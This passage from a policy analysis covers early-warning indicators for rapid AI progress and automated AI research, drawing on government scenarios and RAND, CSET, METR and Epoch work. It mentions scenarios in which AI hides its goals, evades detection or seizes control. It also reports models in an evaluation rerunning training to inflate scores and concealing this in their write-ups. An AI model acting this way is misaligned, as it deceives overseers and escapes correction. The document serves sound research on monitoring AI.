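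The report attaches no indicators to the scenarios. Workshop participants asked for international monitoring of AI capabilities "with concrete metrics and response triggers", but the report contains no such metrics. It recommends ways of detecting a rogue ASI as it emerges but doesn't describe what traces to look for. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves doubted that detection would work, because such a system might hide and then talk people out of acting against it. They considered prevention far safer.

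They did not name a Canadian agency to monitor the indicators either. They addressed their advice to governments in general and hoped for an international monitoring regime. Canada could do little alone, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

Participants who discussed the Hyperpower scenario thought that believing a country had an ASI could set off a conflict, even if the belief was false. Several named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, and one suggested that a rival might attack before the gap in power grew too large. A false alarm from any warning system could therefore do enormous harm, and governments would need strong evidence before acting on signs of this scenario.

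Staff of Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, led two of the discussion groups. The organisation has since published *Foresight on AI* (2026), which uses four scenarios of its own to help officials question their assumptions about AI's capabilities, risks and opportunities.

### The Centre for Future Generations

The EU material comes from a Brussels think tank and not from an EU institution. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in 2025, sorts the possibilities by whether automated research brings rapid progress and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. It has five scenarios, each with two endings:

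- **Plateau:** AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses.
- **Big AI:** A few American companies come to dominate the economy with capable agents.
- **Diplomacy:** Alarming incidents push governments into cooperation.
- **Arms race:** The United States and China compete over military AI.
- **Take-off:** AI systems improve themselves until people can no longer oversee them.

These stories run year by year from mid-2025, so they are easier to turn into observable signs than the British and Canadian accounts of life in 2030. In the Centre's Take-off, AI agents have doubled the pace of algorithm research by mid-2026, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because companies lack the compute to test every idea. In 2027 agents triple the speed of research, and the leading company keeps its best model for internal use. By mid-2028 the two leading companies, one American and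 one Chinese, have automated nearly all of their research.

A reader can compare such dates with events. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026. That has not happened, so at least the scenario's timetable was wrong. Other details are less useful for telling the scenarios apart. In Big AI, agents also speed up research by about 50% by early 2026, but they never become independent scientists. A measured speed-up of that size would fit either scenario, and the difference would appear only in 2027.

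Take-off's two endings are even harder to tell apart. They share the same history up to early 2030, including a few researchers' suspicions that the models only pretend to share human goals. In one ending, the AI systems still serve human welfare and bring abundance. In the other, they assassinate political and corporate leaders in 2032 and take control. Outsiders could not have told in 2029 which ending was coming, because the difference lay in the systems' goals, which nobody could inspect.

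The Centre for Future Generations, writing for policymakers, also projected the compute used in training and the degree of AI R&D automation for each scenario, as rough guides for comparing them. It set no triggers and assigned nobody to follow the two quantities. In its Take-off scenario, American and Chinese officials see regular demonstrations of new systems and stay better informed, while most European leaders still believe that Europe can catch up.

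### What the sets lack without signs

Britain's case for leaving out indicators is reasonable but limited. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed highly capable AI and tested its plans against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It wanted to know how the health system would use and govern such AI, and it could study that without knowing which of the three scenarios was most likely. If a plan works in all three, the department does not need early warning of which one is coming.

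Planning is harder when different scenarios call for different actions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divided their recommendations into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which would matter mainly in one. They advised governments to start on both as soon as possible because sudden advances might leave no time to prepare, though they noted that governments would normally carry out the first group now and hold the second in reserve.

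This advice is sound for preparations that do not conflict, such as emergency plans for an uncontrolled ASI, but it cannot work for all of the bets. In AI Stall the recommended policy is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while in Precarious Precipice it is to consider international limits on how much AI societies adopt. A government cannot fully pursue both policies at once, and without agreed signs it has no orderly way to decide when to switch between them.

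When a scenario has no indicators, officials can explain away any evidence against it. Those who expect Slow Burn can treat each new breakthrough as a passing exception, and those who expect Take-Off can treat each disappointment as a pause. Grabo saw the same habit in warning analysts. Agreeing on indicators would oblige people to say in advance what would change their minds, though it would not end such disputes.

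The problem grows when many departments share one set of scenarios. If each chose its own signs, the Treasury might conclude from employment figures that Augmented Growth was under way, while the Ministry of Defence concluded from chip controls that Take-Off was. Both could be right, since the scenarios can overlap, but ministers would have no common basis for weighing the two warnings.

Without a chosen list of indicators, officials will tend to notice whatever existing statistics measure, and most of those signs appear late. In the British Take-Off scenario, unemployment surges only after the leading systems have outperformed experts, and those systems acquired their hidden goals even earlier, during training. A government that waited for the employment figures would have missed the period when it could have asked developers how much of their research AI was doing.

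## RAND's indicators for the speed of AI progress

RAND's list suits the scenario of a sudden jump in AI capability because most of its indicators concern how fast AI is improving. Sarma and colleagues tied nearly every indicator to a question that experts dispute, which the British, Canadian and European scenario sets do not do. The list is still a think-tank proposal, not a working government system. RAND began the project without a government commission and wrote its advice mainly for US officials. Language models drafted most of the text, and four researchers directed, checked and revised it.

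Sarma and colleagues examined disagreements among AGI forecasters to find "cruxes", meaning factual questions whose answers would shift a forecast. They found three: whether current methods will reach AGI if developers keep adding compute and data, how quickly AGI would change the economy, and how quickly AI will improve further once it matches people on key cognitive tasks. They then chose indicators that officials can observe and act on, and grouped them into five domains.

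### Five domains and the disputes behind them

| Domain | What to monitor | Question in dispute | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on tests that reward new reasoning over memorised answers | Can current methods produce general reasoning? | Level with experts on some tests, well below on the most novel |
| R&D automation | Share of AI research and engineering that AI does; its part in finding new research directions | Would automated research greatly speed up progress? | Large reported productivity gains; people still set the direction |
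| Economic utility | Productivity at different skill levels, depth of adoption, national statistics | How long does a new ability take to change the economy? | Gains for some workers, nothing visible in national figures |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether capability keeps rising with cost | Do returns diminish at very large scale? | Runs costing $100 million to $1 billion |
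| Sensitive capabilities | Results of government agencies' tests in hacking, biology and autonomous operation | None; the row serves security planning | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

On fluid intelligence, one camp expects more compute and data, with modest design changes, to take today's kind of model to AGI. The other expects a plateau because it thinks today's models lack abilities such as causal reasoning. Both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so rising scores alone can't show which camp is right. Sarma and colleagues therefore want tests whose tasks differ from the training data, and they expect the most informative results from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If models at that scale can solve unfamiliar problems with many steps, that would support the first camp. Their assessment of current models quickly became outdated.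 It places models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to defeat memorisation, but another chapter of their report lists a score of about 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

Forecasters disagree about how much automating R&D will speed up AI progress. Some expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with each step visible to outsiders before the next. Others expect a feedback loop inside the leading companies that produces years of progress in months. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to limit progress no matter how much of the research AI does. A rapid rise in the share of research that AI handles would be only weak evidence for the second view because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, developers may need more automation just to keep up the current pace.

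Economic utility is the hardest indicator to interpret. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, yet national productivity figures barely moved. Electricity also took decades to show up in such statistics, so nearly flat figures are consistent with both slow adoption and the early stage of a large change. Workers' impressions do not help much. In one randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

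Compute is easier to count. Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Spending alone does not show how much capability each extra dollar buys, which is the point in dispute. An official would have to plot training costs against test results and look for the point where the curve flattens.

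The last entry in the status column is out of date. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human input, for about $1,000 each. They ran the attacks in an offline test, and the same approach failed against Chrome.

Sarma and colleagues describe a sudden jump in which capabilities advance quickly inside companies while the economy hardly changes, leaving outsiders with little to see until a company decides to release something. In that case, the first two rows would probably move sharply while economic utility stayed flat. Merging the five domains into one score would hide this difference, which is what a government would most need to notice.

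### Which signals are robust

Sarma and colleagues separately rated six signals that people often cite in arguments about AGI dates. They rated compute trends, capital investment, and the movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and predictions of a specific year and forecasts of economic impact as low. The ratings cover how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date.

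The high rating for shifting forecasts looks generous. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved in the same direction. In the largest survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors line up. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

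A robust signal can still have little diagnostic value. Investors would spend heavily on chips both before a sudden jump and during ten years of steady growth, so high spending does little to distinguish the two. Sarma and colleagues did not rate the robustness of demonstrated abilities, because abilities are harder to measure. Fluid intelligence and R&D automation, the domains that would move first in a jump, therefore have no robustness rating.

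### Two triggers and a caution about tripwires

The report's two sample triggers for revising the slower scenarios are AI autonomously completing multiweek software engineering projects and the 50% threshold for automated AI research described earlier.

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. They urge caution because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people contest their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They instead see indicators as useful for "ongoing assessment and building shared vocabulary".

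The two positions are compatible if a trigger prompts only a review, but two of the three objections still apply. Officials who cannot specify a threshold for action will also struggle to specify one for a review, and they can argue just as long about whether it has been reached.

The historical evidence supports the caution less than it first appears. No government had agreed beforehand to act if a model passed the bar exam, so the lack of reaction shows how officials behave without triggers. But the evidence does show that people would have chosen some bad triggers. One set in 2020 at human-level scores on a general knowledge test would have been met by about 2023, and little happened in the following months to justify an emergency response.

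The caution is also harder to defend for some policies than for others. Sarma and colleagues think help for displaced workers can follow observed economic effects, and support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. They think security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities before release and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which already comes close to a tripwire.

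Both sample triggers need a measuring rule before anyone could use them. "More than 50% of AI research" might refer to tasks, working hours or lines of code. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, but writing code takes up only 30% of its researchers' time, the company has passed the trigger measured by lines of code but is only at 27% measured by working hours.

Whether the software trigger has been met is equally debatable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (translated it into code that a computer can check) in 30 hours. Specialists would need far longer than a few weeks for that, so the trigger has arguably been met. The model also helped Anthropic's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, but those projects would not count as autonomous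 because engineers took part. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees on real tasks.

### When the trend alone reaches two weeks

Time horizon estimates from the evaluation organisation METR would put a number on the software trigger. The British government's 2026 scenario report gives horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, which works out to one every 3.1 months.

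Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the calculation is:

doublings needed = log₂(80 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.7

time needed ≈ 2.7 × 3.1 months ≈ 8.4 months

If the trend simply continues, models would therefore reach two-week tasks in October 2026. Passing the trigger at about that time would be evidence against forecasts of slow progress, which is how Sarma and colleagues use it, but it would not point to a sudden jump.

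The date depends heavily on the growth rate and the starting point. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series and 131 days for models since 2023. An older set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by about a fifth. The starting point is even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the February figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The test contained few tasks hard enough for the model.

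| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (British figures) | February 2027 | October 2026 | March 2026 |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | July 2027 | January 2027 | March 2026 |
| 196 days (METR, whole series) | March 2028 | July 2027 | March 2026 |

The width of the interval also limits what the measure can detect. The upper end is about 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings, which is 11 months of progress at the British pace. A new model would have to be most of a year ahead of the trend before its horizon stood out clearly. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the interval for Opus 4.6 extended down almost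 to five hours, so the test could barely rule out no improvement, even though the estimate had more than doubled in ten weeks.

Estimates of time horizons also depend on analysts' choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The British series starts at 4 minutes, within the easier range, so its average pace probably overstates how fast horizons grow beyond 30 minutes.

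These dates also assume a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about an hour, and even at the British pace it would not reach two weeks until about September 2027. Whoever adopts the trigger has to choose a success rate, and choosing 80% instead of 50% delays the date by nearly a year.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update, described these capabilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons in the earlier plot doubled every four months, and some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially. With a four-month doubling time, models would reach the two-week task in January 2027, three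 months later than the British figures imply.

The update also found a weakness that a single time horizon would not show. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but progress there may not carry over to work that depends on judgement. A model could pass an 80-hour threshold on checkable software tasks and still fail a two-week project with loosely stated goals.

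### Testing Claude Fable 5.2 against the trend

Some apparent jumps in ability come from how people score a test. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly showed smooth improvement once the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a finer measure. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. An index built from many benchmarks reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

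The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart, even after individual benchmarks have saturated. The scale has no natural unit. Its main use in warning is to show whether new models reach given scores on schedule.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model held the record when it was released, between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174. Bogaart and colleagues noted that this beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, and was above the trend.

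For that date the line gives 167.9, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 was therefore 6.1 points above the line and almost exactly at the top of the interval. Dividing by the slope converts the gap into time:

6.1 points ÷ 14.2 points a year ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

The result is unusual, since none of the 13 models used to fit the trend line had scored more than 1.7 points above it. But it is not a sudden jump in the sense of abilities arriving years early. A model one year ahead of the trend would have scored about 182, and a model two years ahead about 196.

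Chance could explain some of the gap. Even if the trend never changed, about one new record in 20 would land above the interval. Records have come roughly every seven weeks, so treating every such score as an alarm would produce a false alarm every two to three years. Epoch AI has also changed its scoring method since it fitted the line. Scores for stronger models moved by only about one point on average, but Fable 5.2 is so close to the edge of the interval that one point decides whether it falls inside.

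Other scores make pure chance less likely. The line would not have reached GPT-6 Astra's 169 until early December, so that model was also ahead of schedule. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each record has to beat the last one, so high scores tend to follow high scores. The stronger evidence is that GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company than Fable 5.2, soon joined it at the top of the index. A fluke in one company's model would not explain that, although a fault in the upper part of the scale could affect both.

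Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that Fable 5.2 was "just one data point". Scores from later models will show what kind of change it was, if any. The old trend line reaches about 175 by May 2027. The best score by then should be about 181 if progress jumped once and then returned to its former pace, or about 188 if the pace has doubled. The prediction interval extends about six points above the line, so telling these cases apart will probably take at least six months.

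An earlier change took much longer to establish. Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's analysis included a model released in November 2025, so it appeared at least 19 months after the acceleration began. In a fast scenario, a government that waited for that much statistical confidence would learn about the acceleration after most of it had happened.

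### Anthropic's disputed threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold for the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of research must plausibly be the cause. In early November 2026, the company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

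Days later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

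This supports part of RAND's caution. The threshold specified a number and a cause, but people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it, because the best estimate was at the threshold and the uncertainty extended well above and below it. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement, since Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The threshold was still useful in giving the dispute a definite question and leading Anthropic to take a public position on it.

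The estimate also allows a rough comparison with RAND's 50% trigger. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did part of the research instantly and people moved to the rest, automating half the work would double the pace, and a pace of 1.7 would correspond to automating about 41%. Real research also involves waiting for experiments to run, so AI may have to do a larger share of the human work to achieve the same speed-up. Anthropic could therefore be close to the trigger or already past it, depending on how planners count the share of work automated.

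People who accept the estimate disagree about what it implies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that METR had seen no clear bottleneck, and wrote that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, less than a year away. Lifland and colleagues now expect a fully automated AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

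In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the assessment as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. For progress to sustain itself, better models must supply more research labour, that labour must increase the total research effort, and the extra effort must yield still better models. He argued that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage could still appear later. A single estimate of 2 therefore cannot show whether acceleration will continue. A government would learn more from quarterly estimates, made the same way each time, that showed whether the speed-up was still growing when compute was not.

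## CSET's indicators for automated AI research

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on whether faster AI research would sustain itself. For a day and a half, people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society discussed how far AI might take over AI research and what signs would show it happening. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported the findings six months later and listed 14 indicators. The list is a draft that Toner and colleagues called incomplete, and there is no sign that any government uses it.

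The participants agreed that developers already used their newest models for research, often before releasing them. One machine learning researcher reported that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Participants gave very different odds for an intelligence explosion, but broadly agreed that one was possible and that governments should prepare for it now. When it came to early warning, they worried most about research accelerating in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside it.

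### Four models of automation

Toner and colleagues noticed that participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. They described four.

In the **explosion** model, AI does a growing share of the research. The gain is small at first, perhaps 20% over what people would achieve alone. Better models then take on harder work, and the gain grows to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times. Faster research also removes the obstacles that slowed it, and people gradually stop taking part in the work or understanding it.

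In the **fizzle** model, automation spreads the same way, but each round of research yields too little improvement to drive the next. Capabilities level off fairly early even though AI does more and more of the work.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between an explosion and a fizzle. Suppose the latest generation of models took six months to develop and each generation makes research 20% faster. If each new generation also needs 10% more research than the one before, development times shrink, and the tenth generation from now takes 2.5 months. If each needs 30% more research, development times lengthen, and the tenth takes more than 13 months. But the next generation would take 5.5 months in the first case and 6.5 in the second, a difference that an ordinary delay could easily hide.

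The **Amdahl's law** model takes its name from a rule in computer science: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster AI does it, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

A research project might need 100 days of work, 60 for writing code and running experiments and 40 for choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI does the 60 days of work ten times as fast, that part takes 6 days and the whole project takes 46, making it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 40 days would remain, so the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

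| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The last few tasks to automate matter far more than the first ones. People who expect an explosion think AI will take over the last tasks too, while people who favour the Amdahl's law model think some of them, such as devising whole research programmes, will stay with humans and keep progress at a manageable pace.

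In the **expanding pie** model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Spreadsheets similarly took over accountants' arithmetic and left them with more analysis to do. AI research might move very quickly, but people would remain central to it.

### The 14 indicators

Toner and colleagues sorted the indicators into three groups because they doubted that any single kind of measurement would be reliable.

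The first group covers broad abilities that AI would probably need before it could automate most research. One is reliably completing tasks that take people a long time, ideally several months or more. The only ready-made measure was METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which had people and AI agents attempt the same 170 tasks. The paper extrapolated that AI would reach one-month tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress has since been faster. If the time horizon doubles every four months from its February 2026 level of 12 hours, it would reach 167 hours in about May 2027, though only at a 50% success rate.

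The other two broad abilities are handling "messy" tasks and learning on the fly. A messy task has vague instructions, depends on a lot of background knowledge, involves other people or has no clear test of success. Learning on the fly means accumulating facts and skills, as an employee does in the first months of a job.

The second group consists of benchmarks for AI research itself. Toner and colleagues arranged them as a ladder of four rungs, in rough order of difficulty:

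1. Software and hardware engineering, such as fixing bugs, managing computing clusters and designing chips.
2. Conducting experiments, including gathering and analysing the data.
3. Ideation, meaning proposing experiments and working out what their results imply.
4. Strategy and leadership, such as setting a research direction and running a whole campaign of experiments.

Toner and colleagues knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for conducting experiments and none for ideation or strategy. A realistic test of the upper rungs needs a working codebase, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep their own private, and models may have seen public ones in training. The researchers also warned that data on the upper rungs might arrive only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggested measuring how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next.

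The third group, signs inside companies, reflects real work, but these tend to be trailing indicators, and companies may not want to reveal them. Toner and colleagues marked the indicators that looked especially easy to collect now and those that would be especially valuable.

| Indicator | Easy to collect now | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad abilities** | | |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
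| Messy tasks | | Yes |
| Learning on the fly | | Yes |
| **Research benchmarks** | | |
| Software and hardware engineering | Yes | |
| Conducting experiments | Yes | |
| Ideation | | |
| Strategy and leadership | | |
| **Signs inside companies** | | |
| How R&D spending is divided | | |
| Hiring and layoffs in R&D | | |
| Size and sophistication of the tasks handed to AI | | Yes |
| The kinds of task that research involves | | |
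| Gap between internal and public models | Yes | |
| Measurements of AI R&D progress | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' own impressions | Yes | Yes |

A company's spending can show how much it trusts AI's judgement, for example in how much compute it gives to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. A company that lays off junior engineers while hiring senior scientists could be expecting to automate engineering first. But if automation came quickly, a company might sideline its staff before it changed its hiring. One measure of R&D progress is the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss, a score for how badly a model predicts its training data. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to reach a given loss and this year's need 25, the methods are now four times as efficient.

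Toner and colleagues did not set a trigger for any of these indicators. They offered several options for getting companies to disclose the data but did not choose one.

### Which signs separate the four models

The marks for value do not show which indicators would distinguish the four models. The table lists what each model implies for four signs. These implications are an interpretation of the models and do not come from the CSET report.

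| Sign | Explosion | Fizzle | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of today's research tasks | Rises to nearly all | Keeps rising | Stops at a ceiling | Keeps rising |
| What researchers still do | Almost nothing | Less and less | The same hard tasks as before | New kinds of task |
| Pace of progress if compute stays constant | Keeps accelerating | Accelerates, then slows | Levels off at a faster pace | Can be fast, but depends on people |
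| Scores for ideation and strategy | Rise soon after the lower rungs | May rise, then stall | Stay low | High on old tasks, low on new ones |

In the early stages, AI's share of the work rises and progress speeds up in every column. A government that saw only these two signs could tell that automation was under way but not where it was heading, which would still be useful.

Indicators can differ greatly in how well they distinguish the models. Suppose an official gives each of the four models a 25% chance, and puts the probability that time horizons keep growing over the next year at 95% under an explosion, 85% under a fizzle, 80% under Amdahl's law and 90% under an expanding pie. Seeing that growth would change the models' chances only to about 27%, 24%, 23% and 26%, respectively.

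Now suppose the official learns that researchers have taken on new kinds of work that AI can't do. If the chance of this finding is 10% under an explosion, 20% under a fizzle, 30% under Amdahl's law and 70% under an expanding pie, the probability of an expanding pie rises from 25% to 54% and that of an explosion falls to 8%. These chances are also invented, but a different order would be hard to justify. Tracking the kinds of task that research involves would distinguish the models better than tracking time horizons, yet Toner and colleagues marked time horizons as easy and valuable and gave the kinds of task neither mark.

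Automation rises in both an explosion and a fizzle, so distinguishing them requires a different sign. The best candidate is the pace of progress when compute isn't growing, measured the same way several times in a row. Toner and colleagues rated measurements of R&D progress highly, and here their rating matches how useful the indicator is for telling the two scenarios apart.

Participants also disagreed about how much automated AI research would matter outside AI companies. Some thought that an AI able to do AI research could obviously do most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of data from each new field, or a long series of real experiments in which each result shaped the next. If the second group is right, there will be a delay between automated research and its effects on the wider world, and governments could use that time to respond. Progress in learning on the fly would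 shorten the delay by letting an AI learn a new field from little data.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

The participants with strong views fell roughly into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in at least some important areas. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain why evidence against its view would turn out to be temporary.

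In 2025, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which looked like a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress could reply that the software connecting models to computers was poor and that performance would catch up once it improved. A rising share of automated tasks looks like evidence for fast progress, but people who expected slow progress could reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them only brought the next obstacle closer. If no serious bottleneck has appeared so far, either none exists or it has not yet started to matter.

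Each camp's view makes both outcomes likely, so the ratio of the two likelihoods stays near 1 and either outcome is weak evidence for one view over the other. Toner and colleagues concluded that it might be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

This is a serious problem for a warning list, but more serious for some evidence than for other evidence. Explaining away a result implies a prediction. Someone who blames poor software for a model's failure is predicting better results once the software improves, and a government could ask when they expect that to happen. Someone who says the automated tasks were unusually easy is predicting much slower progress on messy ones. If officials recorded these predictions with dates, each camp would find it harder to keep its view unchanged after several of its predictions failed. The record would not show in 2026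 what AI research will look like in 2029, but it would make the debate more informative over time.

### The ladder and the evidence of late 2026

Much of the data that Toner and colleagues wanted has started to appear, mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how often AI agents completed the research tasks that staff gave them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may account for only part of the increase.

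Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model for its users). Writing that code is on the lowest rung of the CSET ladder.

Checking training runs arguably belongs on the second rung, conducting experiments. If so, agents do better at some second-rung work than at some first-rung work, and AI isn't climbing the ladder in order. Toner and colleagues partly allowed for this, noting that the rungs overlap and that designing a new software system can be harder than running a simple experiment. But the overlap undermines their idea of timing the climb, because a government that waits for engineering to be solved before worrying about the higher rungs could wait too long.

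Epoch AI's InnovationEval reached the third rung because agents had to come up with an idea as well as test it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how it tested whether an agent could invent a training method as good as a recently published one, which trains a model on lessons from its own mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, cut off their internet access and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the published method.

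GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times. The improvement also seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

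Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training but still could not match it. Fable 5 also failed to match it when Epoch AI gave it the text of the original paper. Owen and Bye concluded that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. The evidence is narrow because this round of the test used a single published method for comparison, and models might do better or worse against another.

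The camp that expects slow progress can cite the 15% figure and the false success, which forces people to check every result. Those who expect fast progress can cite OpenAI's success rate, which doubled in seven months, and Owen and Bye's remark that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The most useful follow-up would be to repeat InnovationEval on newly published methods, which Epoch AI plans to do.

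Tests of this kind need a lot of computing power. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with academic partners, is building a benchmark in which agents try to improve on the recipes that people used in open model-development projects. One of its sample tasks needs 18,432 hours on a high-end Nvidia chip for each run, about six times what Epoch AI gave each agent. The strategy rung still has no established benchmark. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* gives indirect evidence. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

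Models also appear weak at messy tasks, since none that Hong tested did Epoch AI's real work to the standard it expects of employees.

### Signs inside the companies

Spending has changed fastest. According to the September report, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400, which would come to $600,000 a year over 250 working days, although OpenAI does not pay its own list prices. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. Running time is a poor measure of useful output, because an agent stuck on a problem also adds hours.

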